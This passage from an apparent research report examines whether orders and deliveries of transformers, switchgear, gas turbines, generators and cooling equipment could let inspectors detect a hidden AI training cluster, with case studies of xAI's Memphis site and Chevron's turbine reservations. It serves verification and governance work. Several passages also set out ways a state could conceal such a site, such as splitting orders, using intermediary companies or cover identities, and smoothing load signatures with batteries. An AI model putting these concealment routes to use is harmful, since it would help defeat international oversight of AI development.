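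Bushings and on-load tap changers, which transformer makers buy from suppliers, cause many of the delays. Bushings are insulated conductors that carry current through the wall of the transformer's tank, and on-load tap changers adjust the voltage while the transformer is running. Few suppliers qualify to make either, and one missing part holds up the whole unit. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports lead times of two years for bushings alone. Fayyaz estimates that factories for large transformers run at about 70 percent of capacity on average, which suggests that shortages of parts or skilled staff, or factories in the wrong region, limit output more than floor space does.

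New factories are also slow to open. A Hitachi Energy executive quoted in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) says that buying the production machinery can take two to four years, and that new engineers need time to learn custom design. But much of the investment is well advanced. Siemens Energy expects to start production at a plant in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have the largest US factory for large transformers running in Virginia by 2028. Rystad expects manufacturers worldwide to add nearly 200,000 MVA of annual capacity in 2026, with the United States adding the most. Shorter waits would help honest builders, but would also give observers less warning time.

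### Whose order books an inspector would need

Hitachi Energy is the world's biggest transformer maker. *Transformer Orders in 2026* (Fazal, 2026) names it with GE Vernova and HD Hyundai Electric as companies gaining from the surge in demand. Siemens Energy is another large producer. Reliable company market shares are hard to find because manufacturers keep much of their production data private. An inspector who could read these four companies' order books would see many of the largest orders in Western markets, but would miss mid-sized firms such as Virginia Transformer, WEG and India's CG Power, and nearly all of China's production.

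The long lead time for transformers gives early warning only to someone who sees the contract, such as the manufacturer, its staff or an intelligence service that has penetrated the company. A customs office learns of a transformer when it crosses the border, which may be two years after the order and shortly before installation. By then the building is probably visible from above.

An American project would be fairly exposed on this count. According to the Climate Leadership Council, the United States imports roughly 80 percent of its large power transformers and 50 percent of its smaller distribution units. Mexico supplies 34 percent of the country's transformer imports by value, and Fayyaz estimates that Europe provides about 40 percent of the large ones. These are national averages, though, and a single buyer need not match them. A government that needed three units could order them from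 a domestic factory and let the utilities import theirs.

### Breakers and switchgear

A site on the transmission grid needs high-voltage circuit breakers where the line comes in and medium-voltage switchgear to distribute power among its buildings. Wood Mackenzie found that the wait for switchgear of all voltages averaged 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, down from 47. It also found that demand exceeded supply by 36 percent for high-voltage switchgear and 15 percent for medium-voltage switchgear, so high-voltage buyers probably waited longer than average. For circuit breakers, demand exceeded supply by 30 percent at medium voltage and 20 percent at high voltage. Some high-voltage breakers also need bushings, which take two years to arrive, so those breakers could take nearly as long.

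Medium-voltage switchgear is a poor indicator of hidden AI compute. The ten-month wait for it is shorter than most construction schedules, so a builder could order it after breaking ground. Factories, hospitals and ordinary data centers all use it. Data centers are also buying more electrical equipment of many kinds. Penrod (2026), in *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, reports that the American supplier Hubbell sold over 80 percent more to data centers in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

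High-voltage breakers have fewer buyers, but a hidden site needs only a handful, and every new substation and power plant needs them too. Breaker orders would add little to what an analyst had already learned from transformer orders, except as a check. If someone bought large transformers but no breakers, the transformers might be spares, or the breakers might have come from a source the analyst wasn't watching.

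### Will the shortage last?

Two forecasts of the transformer shortage disagree, and the size of the shortage affects how much warning an order would give. Wood Mackenzie expects the US shortage of power transformers to shrink from 7,373 units in 2025 to 1,106 in 2030, and the shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from 736 to 140, as new factories open and federal support for renewable energy declines.

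Yao and Dvorkin (2026), two Johns Hopkins engineers, expect the opposite in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. They could not get consistent data on factory output, so they estimated supply from raw materials. They started with the capacity of transformers, UPS systems, and converters for solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and car chargers that the United States would need each year through 2030, for growth and to replace worn-out units. They multiplied the capacity of each type by the metal it contains per unit, then compared the total with the metal likely to reach the equipment's manufacturers. Where metal ran short, their model allocated it to grid transformers first.

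If demand grows quickly, copper runs out first, in 2027, and shortages reach 28.5 percent of all equipment by 2030. Grid transformers run short only in 2030, by 14.5 percent, or by 25 percent if a trade dispute cuts material supplies from less predictable countries by 70 percent. If demand grows moderately, the transformers inside data centers still run short from 2027, but grid transformers do not. Trapnell (2026) reports in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* that the researchers estimate data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the shortages.

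Yao and Dvorkin warn that transformers run short so late in their model partly because it gives them priority. The model also shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, when Wood Mackenzie was measuring waits of more than two years. Those waits must therefore have come from limits the model leaves out, such as parts, labor and factory space. Wood Mackenzie's forecast accounts for new factories, so it seems the better guide to the next few years, although it dates from 2025 and demand from data centers has grown quickly since.

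A shortage wouldn't stop a determined state, because it could pay to jump the queue. Dvorkin told Newsweek that well-funded data-center developers already pay a premium for speed, and that utilities have to outbid them. Wood Mackenzie prices an American-made 20 MVA step-up transformer at $1.28 million. At the same price per MVA, the reference cluster's three large units would cost about $15 million, compared with roughly $3 billion for its chips. Even paying double would add little to the cost of the project. A utility that lost its place in the queue might notice, but it would have no obvious reason to suspect a secret AI project.

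### Three transformers among 26,000

Wood Mackenzie's summary gives shortages in units and as percentages, which is enough to calculate rough totals for the American market. In 2025, demand for power transformers exceeded supply by 7,373 units, or 39 percent of supply, so supply was about 18,900 (7,373 ÷ 0.39) and demand about 26,300. The table repeats the calculation for the other types a site might buy. Pad-mounted transformers, which stand in locked cabinets outside buildings, would do the final step down in voltage.

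| Type | Estimated US demand, 2025 | Reference cluster's order | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 26,300 | 3 | 1 in 8,800 |
| Generator step-up units | 1,470 | 3, if the site has its own power plant | 1 in 490 |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | 239,000 | 64 | 1 in 3,700 |

The first row makes the order look smaller than it is, because many of the 26,300 units must be far smaller than 80 MVA. Comparing capacity avoids this problem. Yao and Dvorkin put American demand for all the types of equipment they cover at about 254,000 MVA in 2026. The cluster's large and small transformers total 400 MVA, or one part in 635 of that demand. This is a larger share, but still well within the error of any national forecast.

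An analyst would therefore have to judge orders one at a time, and most large orders have innocent explanations. Fayyaz estimates that American utilities retire about 2.1 percent of their transformers each year, and each has to be replaced. Demand for step-up transformers has grown by 274 percent since 2019, mostly because solar and wind farms need them. Spending on factory construction has nearly doubled in three years. Orders for ordinary data centers most closely resemble those for a hidden cluster, and Wood Mackenzie counted more than 125 gigawatts of planned American data-center projects in early 2025, equivalent to over 800 reference clusters.

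An 80 MVA transformer could serve a steelworks or a town as well as a data center. The smaller transformers near the computer halls may be more distinctive, since Yao and Dvorkin find that data-center models contain about four times as much copper per MVA as conventional ones. A cautious builder could probably use ordinary industrial models instead, at some loss of efficiency.

Tracking materials would be no easier. The three large units contain about 250 tons of steel by Yao and Dvorkin's averages, while manufacturers in the United States used 486,000 tons to make grid equipment in 2024.

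### China's supply

China has about 60 percent of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, according to the state broadcaster's report *中国电力装备提质出海 特种变压器海外订单迎井喷增长* (央视新闻, 2026). CGTN (2026) attributes the estimate to an official of the China Electricity Council, an industry body, while Zheng (2026), in *Role as transformer producer enhanced*, attributes it to the International Energy Agency. CGTN counts around 3,000 companies in the industry. Inspectors would struggle to review that many companies' order books, even with Beijing's full cooperation.

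Most of what these companies make stays in China. Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026) reports output worth more than 300 billion yuan, about $43.5 billion. Exports that year were 64.6 billion yuan, roughly a fifth of output, though the two figures come from different bodies and may not be exactly comparable. That would leave a domestic market of about $34 billion a year. At American prices, the reference cluster's three large transformers would make up less than 0.05% of that market.

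Chinese buyers also wait less. Fayyaz puts the average wait for large power transformers at around 12 months in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 48 to 60 months in Europe. Power Peak Digest reports that one Chinese maker, JSHP Transformer, has delivered medium-sized distribution units to the United States in six months and very large transmission units in a year. Domestic customers presumably wait no longer, and a government project could be served first. The state broadcaster reported in December 2026 that many orders for data-center transformers were already booked into 2027 or beyond, but a 2027 date could then have been only a few weeks away.

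A hidden site in China could therefore order its transformers from a local company about a year before it needed them. To learn of the order, foreign governments would have to rely on an informant in the factory or on intercepted communications. An American project is more likely to leave a trace in Mexico, South Korea or Europe. A rule requiring manufacturers to report their foreign orders would reveal more about the United States than about China, and American negotiators might reject it for that reason.

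China's transformer exports matter for finding hidden sites in other countries. They reached 64.2 billion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, up 23 percent from a year earlier. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) gives the average price of an exported unit in 2025 as 205,000 yuan (about $28,200), which implies some 315,000 units. Most must be small, so an 80 MVA transformer would stand out by price and weight. If China joined an agreement, its customs service could pick out such shipments fairly easily. If it stayed outside, or was helping the buyer, the other members would have to rely on the importing country's records.

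### Orders placed before there is a project

Long waits lead buyers to order earlier. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes developers and utilities reserving factory slots further and further ahead, which leads to delays and cancellations. POWER Magazine reports that utilities treat early purchases as a competitive advantage. According to Global Data Center Hub, developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval.

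Without a shortage, an order for three large transformers from a company with no building permit, grid connection or announced customer would be worth investigating. In the current shortage, it could come from any developer hoping to have a project by the time the transformers arrive. Orders are therefore an earlier but less informative signal than they would be in a normal market. Order books also overstate what buyers will build, since some will cancel and others may reserve more production slots than they need.

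Stockpiling also means that equipment may be bought long before it is installed. Many American utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023 and later ordered fewer, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. Pole-top units are far too small for a data center's main supply, but a state utility could stockpile large transformers in the same way, reserving several dozen for grid upgrades and sending three to a hidden site.

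Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by tracking deliveries instead of judging orders. A large transformer rarely moves once installed, and satellites can see it unless it is under a roof. If manufacturers had to report the delivery address of every unit above, say, 40 MVA, inspectors could check whether each one stood at a known substation, factory or power plant. They would learn of a hidden site a year or two later than from the order, but they would no longer have to guess which buyers had been honest about their plans.

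## Backup generators, gas turbines and gas engines

A builder that generates its own power on site, known as captive power, doesn't have to apply for a grid connection, but it must order turbines or engines and obtain a gas connection, air-pollution permits and a maintenance contract. An order for a very large gas turbine would give the longest warning, because a buyer in late 2026 has to wait three to five years for delivery. But the reference cluster doesn't need a turbine that large, and smaller machines arrive sooner, sometimes from rental companies.

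### Backup sets and captive power plants

A backup generator runs during short tests and grid failures. US air-pollution rules limit an emergency engine to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. A captive power plant runs nearly all 8,760 hours of the year.

Diesel sets burn so much fuel that a site would find it hard to use them as its main power supply while claiming they are for backup. A 3-megawatt set burns almost 800 liters an hour at full load, so the 50 sets that could back up the reference cluster would burn about 940,000 liters a day, or roughly 30 tanker trucks of fuel. A site could manage this during a short outage, but permanent deliveries on this scale would be expensive and very visible. An analyst who finds an order for 50 diesel sets can therefore assume that the site has another main supply and look for it.

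A training cluster needs its main power supply but can run without most of its backup. A captive power plant also needs spare generating units, because it has no grid to fall back on during repairs.

### Four kinds of machine

Diesel sets for data centers usually produce 2 to 4 megawatts each. Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce are among the main makers.

Utilities install heavy-frame gas turbines in large power stations. GE Vernova's 7HA.02 produces about 380 megawatts, two and a half times what the reference cluster needs. A site with only one such machine would lose power whenever that machine needed repair. A builder would more likely choose two or three smaller frame turbines, which produce roughly 40 to 120 megawatts each.

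Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. They typically produce 30 to 60 megawatts and start within minutes, and some come mounted on trailers. GE Vernova, Baker Hughes, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi all sell them. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, makes small industrial turbines that don't derive from jet engines but can do the same job.

Reciprocating gas engines have pistons, like car engines. Models from Caterpillar and Jenbacher commonly produce 2.5 to 4.5 megawatts, while Wärtsilä's largest produces 18.8.

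| Class | Size of one unit | Units for 150 MW, without spares | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel set | 3 MW | 50 | 1 to 2 years |
| Large heavy-frame turbine | 380 MW | 1 | 3 to 5 years |
| Smaller frame turbine | 80 MW | 2 | 2 to 3 years or more |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 50 MW | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 years |
| Small gas engine | 2.5 MW | 60 | 8 to 19 months |
| Large gas engine | 18.8 MW | 8 | About 2 years |

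The wait times for diesel generator sets and aeroderivative turbines are the least certain, because their makers publish less about them. The wait times for gas engines come from individual orders in 2025 and 2026.

### What the order books show

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova had 122 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved at the end of September, up from 116 three months earlier, and expected at least 130 by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts in its order book at the end of June (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Jaffe (2026) gives both 32 and 35 gigawatts for Mitsubishi (*Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). The total is about 225 gigawatts, enough to power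 1,500 reference clusters.

GE Vernova can build about 20 gigawatts of turbines a year. At that rate its 122 gigawatts would take six years, or about four at the 30 gigawatts a year it may reach in 2030. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031. It had by then sold more than half of its 2031 output.

The figures for Siemens Energy are harder to reconcile. The company expected to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts in its 2026 financial year. At that rate, 69 gigawatts would take about four and a half years, but Jaffe gives the wait as about three. Both could be right, since output is growing and some customers ask for later delivery. The wait may also have lengthened since. *Siemens und Siemens Energy* (Jendrischik, 2026) cites a newspaper report that a customer ordering now would get a turbine in 2030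 or 2031.

Because the wait is so long, an order for a heavy-frame turbine could come a year or more before anyone broke ground, well ahead of most other evidence. But as Jendrischik points out, a data center that has to open in two years can't wait for one. A government that decided in 2026 to build a secret site would probably look for equipment it could get sooner, so it is unlikely to place the order that would give inspectors the longest warning.

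Demand for smaller turbines is high too. In its October 2025 earnings call (StatementDog, *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*), GE Vernova described strong demand for aeroderivative turbines and a shift in its orders toward smaller machines, which cost more per unit of power. Baker Hughes's orders for gas technology equipment rose more than fivefold in a year, which Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) links to power generation and liquefied natural gas. High prices have also attracted new suppliers. Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer, agreed in December 2025 to sell 29 turbines of 42 megawatts each to the data-center builder Crusoe, with deliveries due to start in 2027. Inspectors would have to see the order books of these new suppliers as well.

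Gas engines can be delivered sooner. In January 2026, Caterpillar announced an order for 2 gigawatts of them for a data-center campus in West Virginia, with deliveries between September 2026 and August 2027. That is 8 to 19 months after the announcement, although the buyer may have signed somewhat earlier. The reference cluster's 60 engines would be less than a tenth of that order. Wärtsilä sold 15 of its largest engines to an American data center in 2025 for delivery in 2027. Caterpillar's backlog at the start of 2026 was a record $51 billion, but this covers everything the company makes, including construction machinery, so it is a poor measure of the queue for engines.

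### Innocent buyers

Most buyers of gas turbines are unconnected to AI. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year. The company attributes 70 to 80 gigawatts of that to a "base market", driven largely by countries switching from coal to gas, and much of the rest to data centers. Jendrischik, however, cites a Siemens Energy sales executive as saying that data-center developers were placing most of the company's new turbine orders. The two accounts are consistent if the executive meant mainly American customers.

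A 150-megawatt plant would account for less than 1/700 of annual worldwide demand for gas turbine capacity, making it about as hard to notice as the cluster's transformers. Tracking individual turbines looks much more feasible because there are relatively few of them. Siemens Energy's chief executive told Enlit that the company had sold about 200 gas turbines in one year and more than 100 in the first quarter of the next. If turbines average 75 megawatts, roughly what Siemens Energy's deliveries imply, worldwide demand is about 1,500 machines a year. Production is lower, since Wood Mackenzie estimates that factories can build only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. By comparison, American buyers alone want about 26,300 power transformers. Inspectors could plausibly follow every sizable gas turbine from the factory to its installation site, then check periodically that it was still there.

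As with transformers, deliveries would be a better guide than orders, which are running far ahead of production. *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026) reports 38 gigawatts of new orders worldwide in three months, more than half of what the industry can build in a year. Siemens Energy's chief executive told investors that data centers had taken so much capacity that many other buyers had postponed their decisions, so the remaining buyers look more like a hidden AI project than those who postponed.

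Aeroderivative turbines bought for a hidden data center would be especially easy to pass off as equipment for another use. Oil platforms and gas-export terminals use them, utilities run them at times of peak demand, and the LM2500 that GE Vernova sells for power generation also propels warships. A navy could order five without raising questions, and a ship's turbine can drive a generator on land.

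Gas engines are common in oil fields, hospitals, greenhouses and factories. Most of these customers buy a few at a time, so an order for 60 would stand out unless it were split among ten buyers. The same is true of diesel sets, though an order for 50 that would look odd from a hospital would be normal from a commercial data center.

### What China can make for itself

Western order books would reveal even less about a Chinese project than about an American one. In the quarter that Enlit described, the Middle East and China together accounted for only 15 percent of Siemens Energy's orders, compared with 40 percent for the United States.

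Chinese companies are behind Western ones in large gas turbines but can probably meet the needs of a site this size. Dongfang Electric put a domestically developed 50-megawatt turbine, the G50, into commercial operation in 2023. Three of them would supply 150 megawatts with no spare capacity. A Chinese 300-megawatt design had its first ignition test in 2024, and several Chinese manufacturers have built Western models through partnerships with foreign firms. China also makes a turbine of 25 to 30 megawatts, based on a Ukrainian design, for its destroyers. It is less clear how many of these turbines Chinese factories could deliver in a year.

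A Chinese builder could also avoid gas by putting a secret data center beside a coal plant. Many of the country's aluminum smelters run on their own coal-fired plants, and Chinese companies make the boilers, steam turbines and generators. Satellites can see the coal deliveries and large chimney such a plant would need, but a smelter would need them too. For backup, Chinese firms such as Weichai make megawatt-scale diesel generators.

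### Fuel, permits and maintenance

Captive power keeps the site's consumption off the utility's meters, but other people learn about the site instead.

The gas supplier would be among the first to learn about the site. At 38 percent efficiency, typical of a smaller gas turbine, producing 150 megawatts takes about 31 million cubic feet of gas a day. Delivering that as liquefied gas would take nearly 40 tanker trucks daily, so in practice the site needs a pipeline. The pipeline operator would have to know where the gas was going and how much the customer wanted. In many countries, though, the state owns the operator, and a government could connect the site under the name of a fertilizer plant.

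Turbines and engines also emit nitrogen oxides, so a private builder normally needs an air permit that lists each machine. These permits are useful for detecting a company's hidden data center, but a government could exempt its own site.

Maintenance is harder to avoid. Makers of aeroderivative turbines commonly recommend replacing the hottest internal parts after about 25,000 hours, which a plant that powers a data center around the clock reaches in just under three years. Most owners sign a long-term service contract with the manufacturer, whose technicians visit the site. Manufacturers also offer remote monitoring, in which sensors send their engineers readings such as temperature, vibration and electrical output.

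An analyst could learn a good deal about the customer from those readings. A plant that serves a town produces more in the evening than at four in the morning. A data center's load is steadier over the day, but a large training run can make it swing by many megawatts within seconds, when thousands of processors pause together to exchange results. Few factories have loads that swing this way. Batteries could smooth out the swings before they reached the turbines, so a smooth load would not rule out AI.

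Siemens Energy estimates that its technology generates a sixth of the world's electricity. If an agreement gave inspectors access to the service records of the three largest turbine makers, they could check much of the world's gas fleet without visiting it. The owner of a hidden plant would presumably refuse remote monitoring, stockpile spare parts and train its own technicians. But a customer who bought new turbines and declined the service contract would be unusual enough to investigate. Checking service records also works only if the manufacturer knows where its machines are, and Siemens lost track of several turbines when Russia diverted them to Crimea.

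### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis shows how quickly captive power can appear, and how far official records can lag behind it. The company announced the project in June 2024, in a former appliance factory that could draw only about 8 megawatts from the grid. By late July, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted 14 mobile gas generators outside, each producing 2.5 megawatts. They came from a rental company, VoltaGrid.

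In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines in Memphis. Two months later, aerial photographs commissioned by the nonprofit Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The city's mayor said only 15 were operating, but thermal images then showed at least 33 giving off heat.

The Shelby County Health Department granted a permit in July 2025 for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts. Local officials had held that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without a permit. By July, a new substation was supplying 150 megawatts from the grid, and xAI had said it would remove about half of the turbines.

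An analyst who relied on permits would have learned of fewer than half the turbines, and not until months after xAI began generating its own power. The photographs gave a much better count, but only of turbines already in place, so neither source would have given early warning.

Purchase records might have revealed xAI's turbines, but not under xAI's name. The company rented many of them from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine rental business that had previously supplied equipment to oil fields, so a manufacturer's order book would have shown a sale to Solaris. The air permit went to an xAI affiliate called CTC Property. When xAI expanded across the state line to a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, another affiliate, MZX Tech, applied to run 41 turbines. xAI wasn't trying to hide the data center, which its chief executive advertised, but its ordinary commercial arrangements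 still put one or two companies between the turbines' maker and their user, as a secret project would want to do.

Disclosures to investors can help inspectors. Solaris, a listed company, told investors in 2025 about a joint venture with xAI to own roughly 900 megawatts of generating capacity. A listed rental company with a single very large customer has to explain that risk to its shareholders. An agreement could also require rental companies to report the location of each turbine, which would have exposed the Memphis site within weeks.

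### Chevron's order without a customer

In January 2025, Chevron, the investment firm Engine No. 1 and GE Vernova announced plans to build up to 4 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants next to American data centers. The partners had reserved seven of GE Vernova's 7HA turbines and hoped to supply the first power by the end of 2027. They didn't name a data-center customer, and Chevron still hadn't said who would buy the electricity when it chose West Texas for the first plant ten months later. Microsoft became publicly known as the prospective customer only in 2026.

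The turbines therefore came first, then the location, then the name of the user. Anyone who saw the reservation in January 2025 would have had more than a year's lead on the public, but would have learned only that an oil company expected to sell power to an unidentified buyer. Chevron announced what the turbines were for, but a company acting for a secret project could make the same reservation and say it was for a gas field or a refinery.

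Customers now routinely sign slot reservation agreements, which hold a place in the factory's schedule before they sign a firm order. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy turns reservations into orders within 6 to 12 months on average, and that the company expected 90 to 100 gigawatts of orders and reservations combined by the end of September 2026. Inspectors would want to see reservations as well as orders, because reservations come earlier, but they would have to track each one until it named a delivery site. If manufacturers let customers transfer their slots, the eventual user might appear on the contract only shortly before delivery.

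These projects are also large enough that some of their power could be diverted. Seven turbines producing 4 gigawatts average about 570 megawatts each, counting the steam turbines that run on their exhaust heat. Each could power nearly four reference clusters. A state energy company building a plant of that size could divert 150 megawatts to a secret cluster nearby without buying anything extra.

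### Rented, secondhand and other sources of power

Renting generators is the quickest way to avoid a manufacturer's queue, as happened in Memphis. Companies such as Aggreko and APR Energy rent them to utilities, mines and countries with power shortages. The operator of a hidden site could pose as one of these customers, but a rental company will usually want to know where its equipment is and send its own staff to maintain it.

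Secondhand machines leave fewer records than new ones. Buying a turbine from a closed power station involves no new factory order, and the buyer might need only a crane, a heavy truck and an engineering firm to recondition it. An American company, ProEnergy, builds 48-megawatt turbines around used engine cores from retired airliners and has sold 21 of them for data-center projects. The reference cluster would need four, or five with a spare. To monitor secondhand sales, inspectors would need a register of existing turbines that recorded every closure and resale, much as aviation authorities track aircraft.

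Fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, are perhaps the most troubling alternative. Bloom Energy installed fuel cells for Oracle in 55 days in 2025. Each unit is a box that produces about 325 kilowatts and has no tall exhaust stack, so fuel cells may be less obvious from above than turbines. The reference cluster would need more than 460 units, plus the same kind of gas connection. But Bloom dominates the US market, so an inspector with access to its sales records would see most American purchases of this size. No single company's records would show most purchases of diesel sets or gas engines.

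Batteries can't be a site's only power supply, because they need another source to charge them. They can replace diesel generators during short outages and smooth the load of a training run. Supplying 150 megawatts for four hours takes 600 megawatt-hours of storage. Many grid-storage projects are at least that large, so an order of that size would look ordinary.

Wind and solar power combined with batteries are quicker to get than a large gas turbine. GE Vernova booked a German order for four 5.5-megawatt wind turbines in the last quarter of 2026, with delivery to begin in November 2027. The reference cluster would need about 80 of these if they averaged a third of their full output, plus extra batteries or a grid connection for calm weeks. That many turbines would be impossible to hide, but they wouldn't attract suspicion because wind farms are common. A sign of hidden compute would be a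 wind farm that sent much less electricity to the grid than local wind speeds implied.

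## Liquid cooling and chillers

Purchases of cooling equipment seldom give an inspector a signal that is both large and specific to AI. The parts that carry heat away from AI processors have few buyers outside AI and scientific computing, but they are small and usually arrive with the servers or at short notice. The chillers and cooling towers that release the heat outdoors are bulky and take six months or more to arrive, but hospitals, factories and offices buy the same machines. A hidden cluster of older processors could do without the specialized parts.

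### Why dense racks need liquid

Most data centers blow cold air through the racks from units along the edge of the room. *AI and cooling* (Rahkonen, 2025) puts the practical limit of this method at 20 to 25 kilowatts per rack. Placing the coolers between the racks, or in their rear doors, raises the limit to about 50 kilowatts. Above that, operators normally bring liquid to the processors.

AI racks exceed these limits because their designers pack dozens of processors close enough to connect with copper cable. *Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In* (Zhou, 2026) describes a GB200 rack that draws 132 kilowatts. Liquid removes 115 kilowatts of the heat, and air removes the other 17. The newer Vera Rubin rack draws more than 190 kilowatts and has no fans, so its owner can't use air cooling instead.

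TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that 53 percent of AI chips use liquid cooling in 2026, up from about 33 percent in 2025, and forecasts that the share will approach 60 percent in 2027.

### The parts inside the computer hall

The metal plate on each processor, called a cold plate, contains channels about 0.2 millimeters wide. Hoses connect the plates to a manifold, a pipe that divides the coolant among the servers in a rack. Quick-disconnect couplings let a technician unplug one server without draining the others. Zhou reports that a coupling must survive more than 5,000 connections without leaking. A coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid around this loop.

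Cold plates are the most specific of these parts, because each design fits a particular kind of server. An order would show which processor the buyer had, and so roughly how much computing the buyer's power supply could support. But server makers normally buy the plates and fit them in the factory. A data-center builder would order them separately only to convert air-cooled servers to liquid cooling. If an agreement had stopped the sale of new chips, an order for tens of thousands of H100 cold plates from anyone but a declared site would be hard to explain.

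Rubin processors also need a heat spreader, a metal lid attached during packaging. TrendForce names a single supplier, Jentech. Its shipments of these lids are an unusually good way to count how many processors are made, but they don't show where the processors go.

Coolant distribution units look more useful, since a builder often orders them for the building. MarketPublishers' *Global Coolant Distribution Unit for Data Centers Market 2026* puts worldwide sales at about 88,000 units in 2025, mainly to data centers. The average price was $15,000, so most of these units must be much smaller than one megawatt. The Rubin version of the reference cluster has 158 racks drawing about 30 megawatts, so it would need around 30 one-megawatt units plus spares. An inspector could compare deliveries of the larger models with the needs of declared sites, though the same comparison would be impractical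 for transformers. Supercomputers for science, engineering and finance would account for some of the deliveries that declared sites don't explain.

This plan's weakness is that a state might not need to buy the units from a known maker. A one-megawatt model in Trane's *Data Center Line Card* (2026) is only 900 millimeters wide. It consists largely of pumps, filters, valves, sensors and a heat exchanger, all of which factories use for other purposes. Zhou considers the technical barriers very high, citing flow control accurate to within 2 percent and the need to shut off a leak in milliseconds. But a secret project could tolerate more breakdowns than a commercial operator, which would insist on that standard.

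New companies are entering the market. *Frore shows off LiquidJet Nexus coldplate for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) describes a newcomer that makes cold plates with methods from chip manufacturing. Taiwanese firms, which already dominate several of the other parts, are moving into couplings, according to DIGITIMES. Couplings are also easy to substitute. Danfoss advertises one series as fully interchangeable with other vendors' products.

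A builder could avoid cold plates and most couplings by submerging servers in tanks of non-conductive fluid. Rahkonen found this method common in dense cryptocurrency mining but not yet in AI, so an order for the tanks could be mistaken for a cryptocurrency miner's.

### Makers and waiting times

TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025) lists the leading suppliers of most rack-side parts, and I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform and ASIC Chip Upgrades to Boost Liquid Cooling Penetration* lists the leading manifold suppliers. The construction consultancy Linesight has the best recent figures on waiting times for the larger machines. Its *Supply chain* gives about 20 to 43 weeks worldwide for chillers, cooling towers and indoor air handlers, and 26 to 40 weeks for most mechanical equipment in the United States and Canada.

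| Equipment | Some main makers | Approximate wait, 2026 | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | Cooler Master, AVC, Boyd, Auras | Usually arrive in the servers | Supercomputers |
| Quick-disconnect couplings | CPC, Parker Hannifin, Danfoss, Stäubli | Often in stock | Supercomputers, other electronics |
| Manifolds | Cooler Master, Auras | Usually arrive with the racks | Supercomputers |
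| Coolant distribution units | Vertiv, Delta, Boyd | Probably some months | Supercomputers |
| Chillers | Trane, Carrier, Johnson Controls, Vertiv | 26 to 40 weeks | Hospitals, offices, factories |
| Cooling towers | Baltimore Aircoil, Evapco, SPX | 20 to 43 weeks | Large buildings, power plants, factories |
| Dry coolers | Güntner, Kelvion, Modine | Probably some months | Factories, power plants, cold stores |

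The figure for coolant distribution units is a guess. Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech* quotes the chief executive of LiquidStack, which makes the units, as saying in 2025 that demand was four to five times supply and that some competitors were quoting delivery times of a year. Manufacturers have since added capacity.

Coupling orders give almost no advance warning of a new data center. Stäubli's *LQD Quick Couplings* mentions cabinets with hundreds of connectors, so even the 158 Rubin racks could contain tens of thousands. But *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Danfoss has its distributors hold a minimum stock of hoses and couplings for rush orders, and makes more than customers forecast. The manufacturer's records might therefore show only a routine restocking, and the buyer would be identifiable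 from the distributor's sales records.

The top of the range above may be too low for chillers. Compute Law Blog gives lead times of 40 to 60 weeks for centrifugal models above 500 tons, the type used in large water-cooled plants. The shortage is still much milder than for large generators, which take 100 to 105 weeks in the Americas according to Linesight. Buyers therefore have less reason to reserve chillers for projects that may never happen, so a chiller order is probably stronger evidence of a real building than a transformer order.

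### What each size of site needs

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling plant of hidden sites with that of ordinary American buildings, using a 2018 government survey of commercial buildings.

| Site | Likely cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, and 3% of the rest |
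| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW | Two to six packaged air-conditioning units | On 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A 10-megawatt cluster stands out because its building is unusually small for one with cooling towers. The cluster fits in about 2,000 square meters, while cooling towers usually belong to buildings at least nine times larger. An analyst with only a sales record would have to look up the delivery address to notice the mismatch, and a builder could avoid it by putting the cluster inside a large factory.

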